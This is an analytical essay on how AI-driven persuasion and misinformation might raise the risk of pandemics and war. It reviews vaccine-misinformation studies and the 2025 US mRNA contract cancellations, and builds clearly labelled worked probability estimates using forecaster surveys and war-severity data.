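Ten more people willing to cause a pandemic make a large difference only if the ability to cause one becomes fairly common. If that ability is scarce, they make almost no difference. They also hardly matter if it becomes very common, because the people who were already willing would almost certainly cause a pandemic without them.

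In the first three rows, making the weapon ten times harder to build would reduce the danger far more than preventing those ten conversions. This supports the narrow rules that focus on help with weapons. But the calculation treats all willing people as equally able, and converting one experienced virologist could be more dangerous than converting a thousand angry teenagers.

Unlike most individuals, many governments could build a biological weapons programme if they wanted one, so their intentions matter more than their access to AI. Misleading a few officials about a rival may therefore be more dangerous at present than radicalising isolated individuals. But a government may never use a weapon it makes, so a pandemic would probably also require an accident or a war.

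Researchers can directly measure part of the ability to make biological weapons. In a 2025 trial, the research organisation Active Site gave 153 beginners laboratory tasks and let a randomly chosen group use AI. About 5 per cent of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with about 7 per cent of those who had only the internet. This difference could easily be due to chance. AI models have improved a great deal since then, so researchers need to repeat the trial with current ones. They should also test people with some scientific training, since Aum's scientists were not beginners.

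Intention is harder to measure, but AI companies have useful records. They could count how many users express a wish for mass death, and check whether such wishes usually appear before or only after long conversations with a chatbot. They could also randomly vary the chatbot's response, for instance by ending the conversation with some of these users and arguing with others, and see who returns to the subject. When police arrest someone for planning a mass killing, investigators could publish a timeline showing when the person first wanted to kill and when they first discussed it with AI.

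AI persuasion adds very little to the risk from individuals if beginners and trained scientists continue to fail even with the best models, and if most violent users held their beliefs before they talked to a chatbot. But if many beginners and scientists start to succeed, even a few cases in which a chatbot clearly created the wish to kill would be a serious warning.

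## Whether misinformation weakens defences against a pandemic

Once a dangerous pathogen is spreading, the death toll depends partly on whether people accept vaccines and quarantines and how well their government has prepared. Misleading stories made some people less willing to get vaccinated against Covid-19, though probably not enough to cause a catastrophe on their own. Misinformation may do more damage when the people running a health department believe it. Nobody has measured AI's share of the harm in either case.

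### Causing a pandemic and worsening one

A false rumour about a vaccine raises the number of people who die once a pathogen is spreading, whether the pathogen came from a bat, a laboratory accident or a terrorist. It doesn't give anyone the motive or skill to make a pathogen.

Extra deaths can still push an outbreak past the threshold of a million. A badly defended population might also tempt a government already considering a biological attack, but that is speculation.

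Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that the world can hope to handle a worse pandemic well only if misinformation spreads far less than it did during Covid-19. To judge that claim, we need to know how much harm misinformation did then.

### What misleading stories did to vaccination

*Measuring the impact of COVID-19 vaccine misinformation on vaccination intent* (Loomba, de Figueiredo and colleagues, 2021) describes a randomised trial run in Britain and the United States in September 2020, before people in either country could get a Covid-19 vaccine. Some participants saw social media posts containing misinformation about the vaccines, while others saw factual posts. Among people who had said they would definitely accept a vaccine, the misinformation lowered that intention by 6.2 percentage points in Britain and 6.4 in the United States, compared with the factual posts. Misinformation that sounded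 scientific was associated with larger declines.

The trial measured what people intended, not what they did months later. *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions* (De Saint Laurent, Murphy and colleagues, 2022) reports three other experiments, in which seeing a single false story had no significant effect on willingness to get vaccinated. A consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, concludes that misinformation's average effect on intentions is small.

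There is less evidence about actual vaccination than about attitudes to it. A systematic review, *The Prevalence, Features, Influencing Factors, and Solutions for COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation*, found 29 studies that linked misinformation to reluctance or negative views of vaccines, but only four that linked it to lower uptake. Many such links could exist because distrust of vaccines leads people to misinformation, rather than the reverse.

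Even a small drop in vaccine uptake can matter when uptake is near the level needed to stop an outbreak. Suppose each infected person would infect three others if nobody were immune, and a vaccine prevents 90 per cent of infections among people who take it. If a share v of the population takes it, each case leads to about 3 × (1 − 0.9v) new ones. At 77 per cent uptake that is 0.92 and the outbreak shrinks, but at 71 per cent it is 1.08 and the outbreak grows. If only half the population would have taken the vaccine even without misinformation, the outbreak would have grown anyway, and losing another six points only makes it grow faster. Covid-19 vaccines did not block infection this well for long, so refusing one mainly raised a person's own risk of dying.

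In a 2024 *Science* paper, Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated the effect of stories that people saw in ordinary life. According to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), they showed thousands of people headlines from 130 vaccine stories and measured how the headlines changed their willingness to get vaccinated. They then used the results to predict the effect of 13,206 vaccine-related links that circulated widely on Facebook in early 2021, and combined the prediction for each link with the number of users who saw it.

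Stories that fact-checkers had flagged as false were the most harmful to the people who saw them, but they received only 8.7 million of 2.7 billion views. They lowered vaccination intentions by 0.05 percentage points per American Facebook user. Stories that fact-checkers had not flagged, but that still suggested the vaccines were dangerous, lowered them by 2.28 points, or 46 times as much, as reported in CIDRAP's *Study: Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance*. (CIDRAP is an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota.)

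The most-viewed story was a *Chicago Tribune* article about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after getting a vaccine. It received 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged stories combined. The headline was accurate, and the article said the cause of death was uncertain, but most people who see a headline on social media never open the article.

The study's results support the sceptics' view that outright falsehoods reach few people, but contradict the idea that misleading information is therefore harmless. They also make cheap AI forgeries look less important, because a forger would have to reach tens of millions of people to match one newspaper headline. Facebook's recommender system may have helped to spread the headline, but the study did not estimate how many views the system generated.

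In an exploratory analysis, Allen and colleagues estimated that as many as 3 million more Americans could have been vaccinated without the unflagged sceptical stories. Science News' *mRNA vaccines hold promise for many diseases* cites estimates that Covid-19 vaccines saved between 2.5 million and more than 14 million lives worldwide. About 5.5 billion people received at least one dose, so vaccinating 3 million more would have saved roughly 1,400 to 7,600 lives at the same rate. The number could be several times higher, because Covid-19 killed a larger share of Americans than of people worldwide. Even so, it would be far below a million, and flagged falsehoods would account for only a small fraction of it.

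These figures cover one platform, one country and three months, and the researchers inferred the effects from headlines and stated intentions. The figures also leave out any slower damage to trust.

### Trust and infection

Loss of trust could do far more harm than any single false story. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) compared infections in 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021, adjusting for conditions such as altitude, income and season. Countries where people had more trust in the government and in each other tended to have fewer infections, while experts' ratings of countries' pandemic preparedness did not predict infections.

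If trust caused the difference, raising trust in government to at least Denmark's level in every country would have prevented 12.9 per cent of the world's infections (range 5.7 to 17.8 per cent). Doing the same for trust in other people would have prevented 40.3 per cent (range 24.3 to 51.4 per cent). The World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021. If deaths had fallen in proportion to infections, the higher trust in government would have saved nearly 2 million people, and the higher trust in other people about 6 million.

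But Bollyky and colleagues warn that they did not design the study to identify causes. They compared whole countries, and countries with high trust differ from others in many ways. For example, countries with low trust between people tended to have more inequality and corruption. Poor people in crowded housing may distrust their neighbours and also catch more diseases, without the distrust causing the infections. The countries' infection totals are also estimates from a model, and the study left most of the variation between countries unexplained.

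*Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* also found that higher social trust was associated with fewer deaths. It used surveys from 2002 to 2018, so the pandemic could not have caused the differences in trust. Inequality or another long-lasting factor could still have caused both lower trust and more deaths.

Even if trust saves lives, people may lose it for reasons other than misinformation. For example, accurate reporting may show them that their government is corrupt or incompetent. Bollyky and colleagues found no significant link between infections and trust in science, which counts against the argument about misinformation because false claims about vaccines attack that kind of trust most directly. The trust studies therefore show how much harm a loss of trust could do, but not how much of that loss is due to misinformation.

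### The cancellation of American mRNA projects

Misinformation can also weaken a country's defences by influencing its government. On 5 August 2025, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced it was winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. An mRNA vaccine gives the body's cells instructions for making a fragment of a virus, which the immune system learns to recognise. The projects belonged to the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which pays for vaccines and drugs against pandemics and biological attacks. In May, HHS had revoked a contract of nearly $600 million with Moderna for a bird flu vaccine, according to The Cancer Letter's *HHS halts nearly $500M in mRNA-related vaccine contracts* (2025).

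The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said the data showed that mRNA vaccines "fail to protect effectively" against infections such as Covid-19 and flu. He promised to spend the money on safer vaccines that would keep working as viruses mutated. Jay Bhattacharya, the head of the National Institutes of Health, gave a different reason, saying that the public no longer trusted the technology.

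Scientists disputed these reasons. Jeff Coller, who studies mRNA at Johns Hopkins, told Science News that Kennedy's claims were "just factually incorrect". AJMC, a medical news site, reported that the vaccine researcher Paul Offit called the decision "just wrong".

| Reason for the cuts | Who gave it | How well it holds up |
|---|---|---|
| mRNA vaccines protect poorly against Covid-19 and flu | Kennedy | Misleading: protection against infection faded within months, but the vaccines prevented many deaths |
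| One mutation can make an mRNA vaccine ineffective | Kennedy | Misleading: mutations can weaken any vaccine, and mRNA vaccines are unusually easy to update |
| Other kinds of vaccine are safer | Kennedy | Weak: mRNA vaccines can cause heart inflammation, mostly in young men, but this is rare |
| The public no longer trusts mRNA | Bhattacharya | Partly true, but Kennedy helped to create the distrust |

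An immunologist who asked Science News not to name them described the last reason as a feedback loop, in which one official casts doubt on a technology and another cites that doubt as a reason to abandon it. Like the *Chicago Tribune* headline, Kennedy's remark about protection starts from something true and leaves a false impression.

### What the cuts cost

The main loss is probably speed. To make an mRNA vaccine for a new virus, scientists can keep most of an existing vaccine's design and replace the genetic instructions. HHS said it would favour alternatives such as whole-virus vaccines, whose makers usually have to grow the virus in large quantities and then kill it. With a deadly engineered virus, they would have to do that in secure laboratories, which are scarce.

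The difference in speed between mRNA and whole-virus vaccines was smaller in 2020 than people often assume. The United Arab Emirates approved a Chinese whole-virus vaccine against Covid-19 on 9 December, two days before American regulators authorised the first mRNA vaccine. The mRNA vaccine was more effective in trials, but a country that can make both kinds is more likely to have a vaccine that works.

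The figure of 22 projects also overstates the immediate loss. Some projects had apparently already ended. Tiba Biotech, whose contract HHS terminated, said its project did not involve an mRNA product. HHS allowed some late-stage work to finish and left other uses of mRNA alone. Coller was more worried about the message to companies, which may not invest in a vaccine if they doubt the government will buy or approve it.

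By a rough calculation, if vaccines arrived a month later in a pandemic like COVID-19, anywhere from tens of thousands to over a million more people might die. The estimate of more than 14 million lives saved covers about a year of vaccination, or more than a million lives a month. The estimate of 2.5 million covers nearly four years, or roughly 50,000 a month. Nobody has shown that the cuts would cause such a delay, and other countries and companies are still working on mRNA.

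The dispute has continued in 2026. Early in the year, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) refused to review Moderna's mRNA vaccine against seasonal flu, according to *FDA staff scrutinizes evidence supporting Moderna's flu vaccine* (Alvarado, 2026). The agency later took up the application, and in June its outside advisers unanimously supported the vaccine (BioPharma Dive, *Vaccine development*). On 1 August, Lupkin (2026) reported in *FDA weighs a new kind of flu shot* that a decision was close.

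CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* reports that in July the agencies asked for $33.2 billion for BARDA over three years, about six times the $5.3 billion it would get if funding stayed flat. The administration was cutting one kind of vaccine research while its own preparedness officials were asking for this increase. CIDRAP's *Quick takes* reports that an international fund, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, is giving up to $9.7 million more to an American company developing another kind of bird flu vaccine. That may help, but it is far less than the contract Moderna lost.

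### How far misinformation and AI explain the decision

Misinformation probably played a large part in the cancellations. The Washington Post's *RFK Jr. announces end to some mRNA contracts* (2025) reports that the cancellations followed months of pressure from anti-vaccine activists. Kennedy had campaigned against vaccines for about twenty years, and in 2021 he called the Covid-19 vaccine the deadliest ever made. A different secretary might well have kept the projects, since President Trump's first administration had paid for the rapid development of mRNA vaccines and Trump had praised them.

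But false beliefs alone were not enough. Kennedy gained power over BARDA because he joined Trump's campaign, Trump appointed him, and 52 senators voted to confirm him. Many of those people had reasons unrelated to mRNA. Some conservatives also resented vaccine mandates, which they could oppose without believing anything false about the vaccines.

There is no evidence that AI contributed to the decision. HHS did not mention AI in its announcement, and Kennedy held his views long before anyone could use a chatbot. Social media algorithms may have helped anti-vaccine activists find an audience, but it is unclear whether Kennedy would have reached office without them.

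In May 2025 a government report on children's health, from a commission that Kennedy chaired, cited studies that did not exist, and journalists found traces of ChatGPT in its references. The report was separate from the mRNA decision, but it shows that AI's errors can enter official health documents. AI may also make it easier for officials to produce documents that appear to support their mistaken beliefs.

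Officials can also spread misinformation to the public, and a health secretary can reach the whole country without a forged video or a network of fake accounts. According to CIDRAP, American internet searches for vitamin A and cod liver oil rose sharply in 2025 after federal health officials and anti-vaccine celebrities promoted them, without evidence, for preventing and treating measles. The searches do not show that anyone took a supplement instead of a vaccine. In an article that Drollette quotes, the psychologist Lisa Fazio says that conspiracy theorists now run HHS.

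### A deadlier or engineered disease

Covid-19 killed fewer than 1% of the people it infected, and most of the dead were old. An engineered virus might kill a much larger share, including children. People who refused a Covid-19 vaccine because they did not feel threatened might then seek a vaccine against the new virus.

The evidence on this is weak. An Italian survey, *Predictors of the Intention to Be Vaccinated against COVID-19*, found that people who were more afraid of the disease were more willing to get vaccinated, while people who judged the risk to be higher were not. Most respondents were aged 18 to 30, and earlier studies had mixed results. If fear drives people to get vaccinated, a disease that visibly killed young people could overcome much of their reluctance. But frightened people may also believe in false cures, or flee an infected city and take the virus with them.

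People may also become afraid too late. Suppose infections double every four days and victims die three weeks after infection. By the time the first victims die, infections have grown about 38-fold (2^(21/4)) since those victims caught the virus. If people then dismiss the deaths as a hoax for two weeks, infections grow another 11-fold. Misinformation that disappears after a month could therefore do more harm in a fast pandemic than years of vaccine rumours do in a slow one.

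Deliberate release could create further problems. People would ask who made the virus, and any government they suspected would have trouble persuading them to take its vaccine. The attacker could also spread false instructions, for instance by faking a health minister's announcement that a quarantine had ended. AI would make such forgeries easier to produce, and they would appear when accurate information was scarce. No attacker is known to have done this during a pandemic, so its effect is unknown.

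### Accurate health information from AI

AI could also improve the response. Chatbots can talk some people out of false beliefs and answer their questions at any hour, in most languages, when no doctor is available. In a 2025 trial with vaccine-hesitant parents in the United States, Canada and Britain, Neil Sehgal and colleagues found that a short chatbot conversation made parents more willing to have their children vaccinated against HPV, a virus that can cause cancer. The conversation worked no better than standard public health material, so AI may help mainly by reaching people who wouldn't read that material.

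A chatbot's answers also depend on its sources. In the first days of a pandemic, its training data would contain nothing about the new pathogen, so it would have to search for news, some of it false. Official sources may be unreliable too. In November 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed its website to cast doubt on the well-supported finding that vaccines do not cause autism. A company that instructs its chatbot to rely on government health agencies, which used to be sensible, could therefore spread misinformation. It would be better for the chatbot to compare agencies in several countries and say when they disagree.

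### Measuring AI's share

The strongest evidence here is that misleading stories can make people less willing to get vaccinated, and that a story's total effect depends heavily on how many people see it. There is weaker evidence that this reduces actual vaccination, and no one has directly measured how many deaths it causes. The evidence also doesn't show what AI-generated misinformation adds, because the Loomba trial and the Facebook study used material from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

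Researchers could repeat the Facebook study during a measles outbreak or a winter flu campaign. They would need to record which stories AI had written or altered, how many people saw them, and what chatbots told people who asked about the vaccine. To test whether recommender systems affect vaccination, a platform could show fewer alarming vaccine headlines in randomly chosen counties. Researchers could then use vaccination records to count how many people got vaccinated, not just how many said they would.

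## How large the combined effect could be

To calculate how much AI adds to the risk of catastrophe, researchers would multiply the numbers for every link in a pathway, but they don't have those numbers. A worked example with invented numbers shows how small effects combine and which missing number matters most.

### Multiplying the links

Take the route to war that goes through a crisis, such as a border standoff, and suppose AI affects only how often crises happen. The added yearly risk is the change AI makes in the chance of a crisis, times the difference a crisis makes to the chance of war, times the difference a war makes to the chance of catastrophe:

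added risk = (c₁ − c₀) × (w₁ − w₀) × (k₁ − k₀)

Here c₁ and c₀ are the yearly chances of an acute crisis with and without AI. The chance of war is w₁ in a year with a crisis and w₀ in a year without one, and k₁ and k₀ are the chances of catastrophe with and without a war.

Every number in this example is invented. AI raises the yearly chance of an acute crisis from 4 per cent to 4.4 per cent. War follows 5 per cent of crises and breaks out in 0.1 per cent of years without a crisis. A tenth of wars become catastrophes, and catastrophes arise only from wars. The added risk of catastrophe is 0.004 × 0.049 × 0.1, or about 2 in 100,000 a year.

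The formula uses differences because extra crises raise the risk of war only if war is more common in crisis years than in calm ones.

AI may also change what happens during a crisis. Slovic and Lin expect it to worsen leaders' psychological blind spots, speed up escalation and overload them with information, all at once. When AI affects more than one link, the simplest method is to calculate the whole risk twice. Suppose AI also raises the chance that a crisis becomes a war from 5 per cent to 6 per cent:

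| | Calculation | Yearly risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | (4% × 5% + 96% × 0.1%) × 10% | 29.6 in 100,000 |
| With AI | (4.4% × 6% + 95.6% × 0.1%) × 10% | 36.0 in 100,000 |

AI now adds about 6 in 100,000. More frequent crises alone would add 2.0, and more dangerous crises alone would add 4.0. The remaining 0.4 comes from the extra crises also being more dangerous. Bales's polycrisis argument depends on interactions like this one, which are small when AI changes each link only slightly. If AI doubled both the frequency of crises and the chance that each becomes a war, the interaction would account for a third of the added risk.

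### What the product leaves out

An estimate based on one chain of events covers only one route to war or a pandemic. The engineer Martin Hellman estimated the risk of nuclear war from crises over Cuba alone, and in *Nuclear Weapons, Risk and Hope* (2012) he calls the result a lower bound because it ignores every other cause. An estimate for a single AI pathway is likewise a lower bound, because AI might contribute to war by angering a public as well as by misleading a cabinet, and it might contribute to a pandemic too. When the risks are small, their sum is a good approximation of the total.

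Links can also fail together. Suppose a forgery has to get past an analyst, a senior officer, a hotline and a cautious president, and each fails to stop it one time in ten. If the failures are unrelated, all four happen together once in 10,000 attempts. But suppose that in one crisis in a hundred, the government is in such disarray that each check fails nine times in ten, while the average failure rate across all crises stays at one in ten. All four checks then fail about 66 times in 10,000, so multiplying the average failure rates would understate the danger by a factor of about 66.

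AI can also reduce risk, and a modest benefit at one link can cancel a modest harm at another. In the example with 10 per cent more crises, if AI also helps governments expose forgeries and so cuts the chance that a crisis becomes a war from 5 per cent to 4.5 per cent, the total risk falls slightly below its level without AI.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

A sceptic might dismiss the pathway because it has so many steps. Five steps with a one-in-ten chance each have a combined probability of 1 in 100,000, and a sixth would lower it to 1 in a million.

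Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is best known for arguing that AI could destroy humanity, warns in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* against multiplying estimated probabilities for a series of stages in this way. His example is a forecast Nate Silver made in August 2015. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50 per cent chance, and arrived at about 2 per cent. By the following March, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's method implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at 74 per cent, and Trump won the nomination.

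Yudkowsky describes three errors:

1. People estimate each stage as the world looks now, when they should assume that all the earlier stages have already happened. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than anyone thought.
2. They treat a stage as necessary when there is another way round it.
3. They prefer middling probabilities, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages.

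Yudkowsky also gave as a bad example an estimate by the blogger Jeff Kaufman, who had multiplied about 30 probabilities to estimate the chance that cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, would succeed. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that each probability already assumed success at the earlier stages, and that there was only one plausible route to revival. Kaufman added that businesses often multiply estimates for each stage to predict how many people will buy something, and that this works better than guessing the total.

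Both sides accept the arithmetic, and the objection that long chains are improbable is sound when every step is necessary and each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The forged border video cannot start a war unless someone believes it, so the probability of belief should be included in the multiplication. But deep public hatred is not necessary, because a forger can mislead a cabinet directly. Multiplying by a small chance of mass hatred is therefore the second error Yudkowsky describes.

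The first error is a particular danger with crises. If troops are already preparing to attack because of a false report, several safeguards have failed, and the remaining ones may be weaker than usual. Their failure rate on an ordinary day would be the wrong number to use.

Yudkowsky's third error can make a pathway look too likely or too unlikely. Silver's guesses of 50 per cent were too low for stages that Trump was likely to pass. If the true chance that a forgery starts a war is 1 in 10,000, a cautious guess of 1 per cent is a hundred times too high. Listing many routes can exaggerate the risk in the same way. Someone who thinks of twenty independent routes to catastrophe and gives each a modest 1 per cent gets a total of about 18 per cent.

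### How often wars become catastrophes

History provides a check on some of the invented numbers. Clare (2022) uses an average of about one new war every two years, counting conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths. Most stay fairly small. According to Ohio State University's Mershon Center, which summarises the political scientist Bear Braumoeller's book *Only the Dead*, a war that has passed 1,000 battle deaths has about a 2 per cent chance of being as devastating to the countries fighting as the First World War was, and about a 1 per cent chance of being more intense than any international war of the past two centuries.

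Those figures measure deaths relative to population, so a war between two small countries could match the First World War without killing a million people. We can estimate the chance of a million deaths using the *power law* that Braumoeller and others found in the data. It puts the chance that a war with more than 1,000 battle deaths exceeds N battle deaths at (1,000/N)^q. Estimates of q mostly lie between 0.35 and 0.74, with an average of about 0.6. For N = 1,000,000, this gives a chance of 1.6 per cent, with a range from 0.6 to 9 per cent.

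With one war every two years, that is a yearly chance of about 0.8 per cent, or one such war every 125 years. The true rate of catastrophic wars is higher, because these figures leave out civilians. But some other curves fit the historical data better than a power law and predict fewer enormous wars. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) notes that researchers know much less about why wars grow large than about how they begin and end, and that claims of a lasting trend towards fewer or smaller wars remain controversial.

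The worked example assumed that a tenth of wars become catastrophes, which is too high for wars in general but may be reasonable for wars between nuclear-armed states. War also breaks out only about once in 340 years in the example, so it is best read as describing one dangerous pair of states. If there were ten such pairs, and AI affected them all equally, the added risk would be about ten times as large.

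### Estimates for a nuclear crisis

Great powers have never fought a nuclear war, so the risk can't be estimated from past frequency. Hellman's *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* (2009) breaks the risk into steps, much like the worked example. It estimates a 6 per cent yearly chance of an event that could set off a crisis over Cuba, a 33 per cent chance that such an event leads to a major crisis, and a 10 to 50 per cent chance that the crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon. Together these give a yearly chance of nuclear weapon use between 0.2 and 1 per cent, and full-scale war would require a further step.

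The estimate rests on very little data, since Hellman had only three possible triggers in about fifty years, and only one of them led to a crisis. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, has argued that turning the frequency of past close calls into a probability is meaningless, according to Brookings' *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war*. Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophes, replied that this objection applies to counting past events, and that people can still judge the probability and revise their judgement as evidence arrives.

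Hellman's work is more useful for showing when nuclear risk is concentrated. He thinks the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis probably contained more than 10 per cent of all the nuclear risk in the 66 years he considered, which would make it at least 80 times as dangerous as an average month. An effect of AI that appears only in a severe crisis could therefore matter more than a similar effect that lasts through years of calm.

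### What forecasters expect

Other estimates come from surveys and forecasting tournaments. The most detailed estimates for nuclear war are in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. For engineered pandemics, *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports on an older tournament, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a newer survey.

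| Outcome | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons kill more than 10 million people by 2045 | 5% (about 0.24% a year) | 1% (about 0.05% a year) |
| An engineered pathogen kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 3% (about 0.04% a year) | 0.8% (about 0.01% a year) |
| A human-caused epidemic kills more than 100,000 people in 2028 | 0.3% | Not given here |

The answers behind these medians varied widely. A quarter of the nuclear experts gave answers of 1 per cent or less, and another quarter gave 18.5 per cent or more. Long-range forecasts of rare disasters also have no track record, since good forecasters have mostly demonstrated their accuracy on questions that resolve within months.

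The estimates are also getting old. Anderson (2026), in *Is The World Ending?*, reports that a Lancet Commission on threats to health took its odds of human extinction from a tournament held in 2022. The commission published its report in October 2026, but those forecasts predate ChatGPT.

None of these forecasts isolates the effect of information harms. Some participants who gave Williams and colleagues high estimates wrote that disinformation could lead to escalation, but the study's main results don't show how much disinformation adds to the risk. The biosecurity survey does isolate an effect of AI, but through the direct pathway. The median expert estimated an annual risk of 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, although most participants had not expected it until after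 2030.

Persuasion is also more dangerous when the direct risk is higher. If all such epidemics were deliberate, an increase from 100 to 110 willing people, as in the earlier calculation, would add 0.03 percentage points to a yearly risk of 0.3 per cent, but 0.15 points to a yearly risk of 1.5 per cent.

Surveys that do cover disinformation don't provide a probability for the formula. For the United Nations' 2026 Global Risk Report, about 1,300 officials, business people and others assessed 28 risks. According to Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026), 36 per cent of respondents expected large-scale war within a year. That share is not an estimate of the probability of war, and the war with Iran broke out during the survey. Respondents also thought disinformation could increase geopolitical tensions, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN survey shows rising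 fears of major war* (2026), but the UN report describes its rankings as measuring perceptions.

Forecasters could fill this gap fairly easily. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes three workshops in which experts and skilled forecasters estimated the chance of escalation in specific hypothetical crises. Forecasters could repeat the exercise with two versions of each crisis, one with a convincing forgery and one without.

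### A version with published figures

With figures from the nuclear survey, the worked example needs only one invented number. The median expert gave a 5 per cent chance that fighting between Russia and the United States would kill at least 500 people before 2030. If that happened, the expert's estimate of the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 would rise from 5 per cent to 15.5 per cent. These figures imply a risk of about 4.4 per cent without the fighting, so the fighting would raise the risk by about 11 percentage points.

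Now suppose that AI raises the chance of such fighting by a tenth (the invented number), from 5 to 5.5 per cent. The risk of nuclear catastrophe by 2045 then rises by 0.005 × 0.11, or about 0.055 percentage points. Spread over 21 years, that is about 2.6 in 100,000 a year, close to the answer in the first example.

With the superforecasters' figures, the same 10% increase adds only about 0.16 in 100,000 a year. The two well-informed groups' results differ by a factor of about 17, even before counting any disagreement about AI. Both results may also be too high, because Williams and colleagues asked how news of the fighting would change people's forecasts. Those changes could partly reflect the bad relations that fighting is a sign of, whereas the formula should include only the further danger that fighting causes.

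### Which input changes the answer most

In a simple product, doubling any factor doubles the result, so the input we know least about matters most. The table shows how the result of the first example, where AI adds 2 in 100,000, changes when we vary one input at a time. The low and high values are again invented, though the published figures influenced some of them. One of those published figures is John F. Kennedy's guess, cited in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Bunn, 2026), that the Cuban missile crisis had a one-in-three chance of ending in nuclear war.

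| Input | Value in the example | Added risk at a low value | Added risk at a high value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a crisis with AI (4% without) | 4.4% | 0.2 in 100,000 at 4.04% | 20 in 100,000 at 8% |
| Chance that a crisis becomes a war, with or without AI | 5% | 0.4 in 100,000 at 1% | 13 in 100,000 at 33% |
| Share of wars that become catastrophes | 10% | 0.3 in 100,000 at 1.6% | 10 in 100,000 at 50% |
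| Chance that a crisis becomes a war with AI (5% without) | 5% | −2.4 in 100,000 at 4% | 24 in 100,000 at 10% |

AI's effect on what happens during a crisis produces the widest range, and it is the only input in this table that can make the estimate negative. AI could also reduce the number of crises, which would have a similar result. Better data on the history of war would narrow the estimate, but only evidence about AI can show whether AI raises or lowers the risk.

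Part of this input is easier to study than nuclear war as a whole. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) points out that questions about a country's own systems, such as whether its communications work as intended, may be easier to answer than questions about the overall risk. One such question is what share of forged reports get past an intelligence agency's checks.

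### Small probabilities and cheap remedies

Because a catastrophe kills at least about a million people, an added risk of 2 in 100,000 a year amounts to at least 20 expected deaths a year. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* treats 12,000 expected deaths as equivalent to about $100 billion, or roughly $8 million each. At that rate, removing the added risk would be worth at least $160 million a year. Small yearly risks also accumulate. Bunn makes this point about a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000, which comes to nearly 10 per cent over a century.

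Whether to act then depends on the cost of the remedy and how much of the risk it removes. A rule that officials must call back on a known number before acting on a threatening phone call costs almost nothing. Shutting down social networks during every crisis would cost far more than $160 million, and would also stop people from correcting false rumours.

Williams and colleagues give figures for a remedy between these extremes, a secure network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states in a crisis. The median expert thought that the network would cut the risk of nuclear catastrophe by 25 per cent, and that a $500 million campaign would raise the chance of the network being set up from 15 to 25 per cent. The superforecasters expected a 15 per cent cut in risk and a rise from 10 to 18 per cent in the chance of the network being set up.

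On the experts' figures, the campaign would reduce the risk by 5% × 25% × 10%, or 0.125 percentage points. With at least 10 million deaths at stake, that would save an expected 12,500 lives, at $40,000 each. On the superforecasters' figures, it would save about 1,200 lives, at roughly $420,000 each. Even if the superforecasters' figures overstated the effect tenfold, each life saved would cost about $4 million, half the value per life used in the bioterrorism estimate.

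This calculation doesn't depend on how much AI adds to the risk of war. Leaders could use the network to check whether a threat is forged, but also to discuss a real accident or a misunderstanding, so it would be worth having even if AI turned out to reduce that risk. A ban on a useful AI system is much harder to justify with a small probability, because the ban would make war more likely if the system does more to expose forgeries than to create them.
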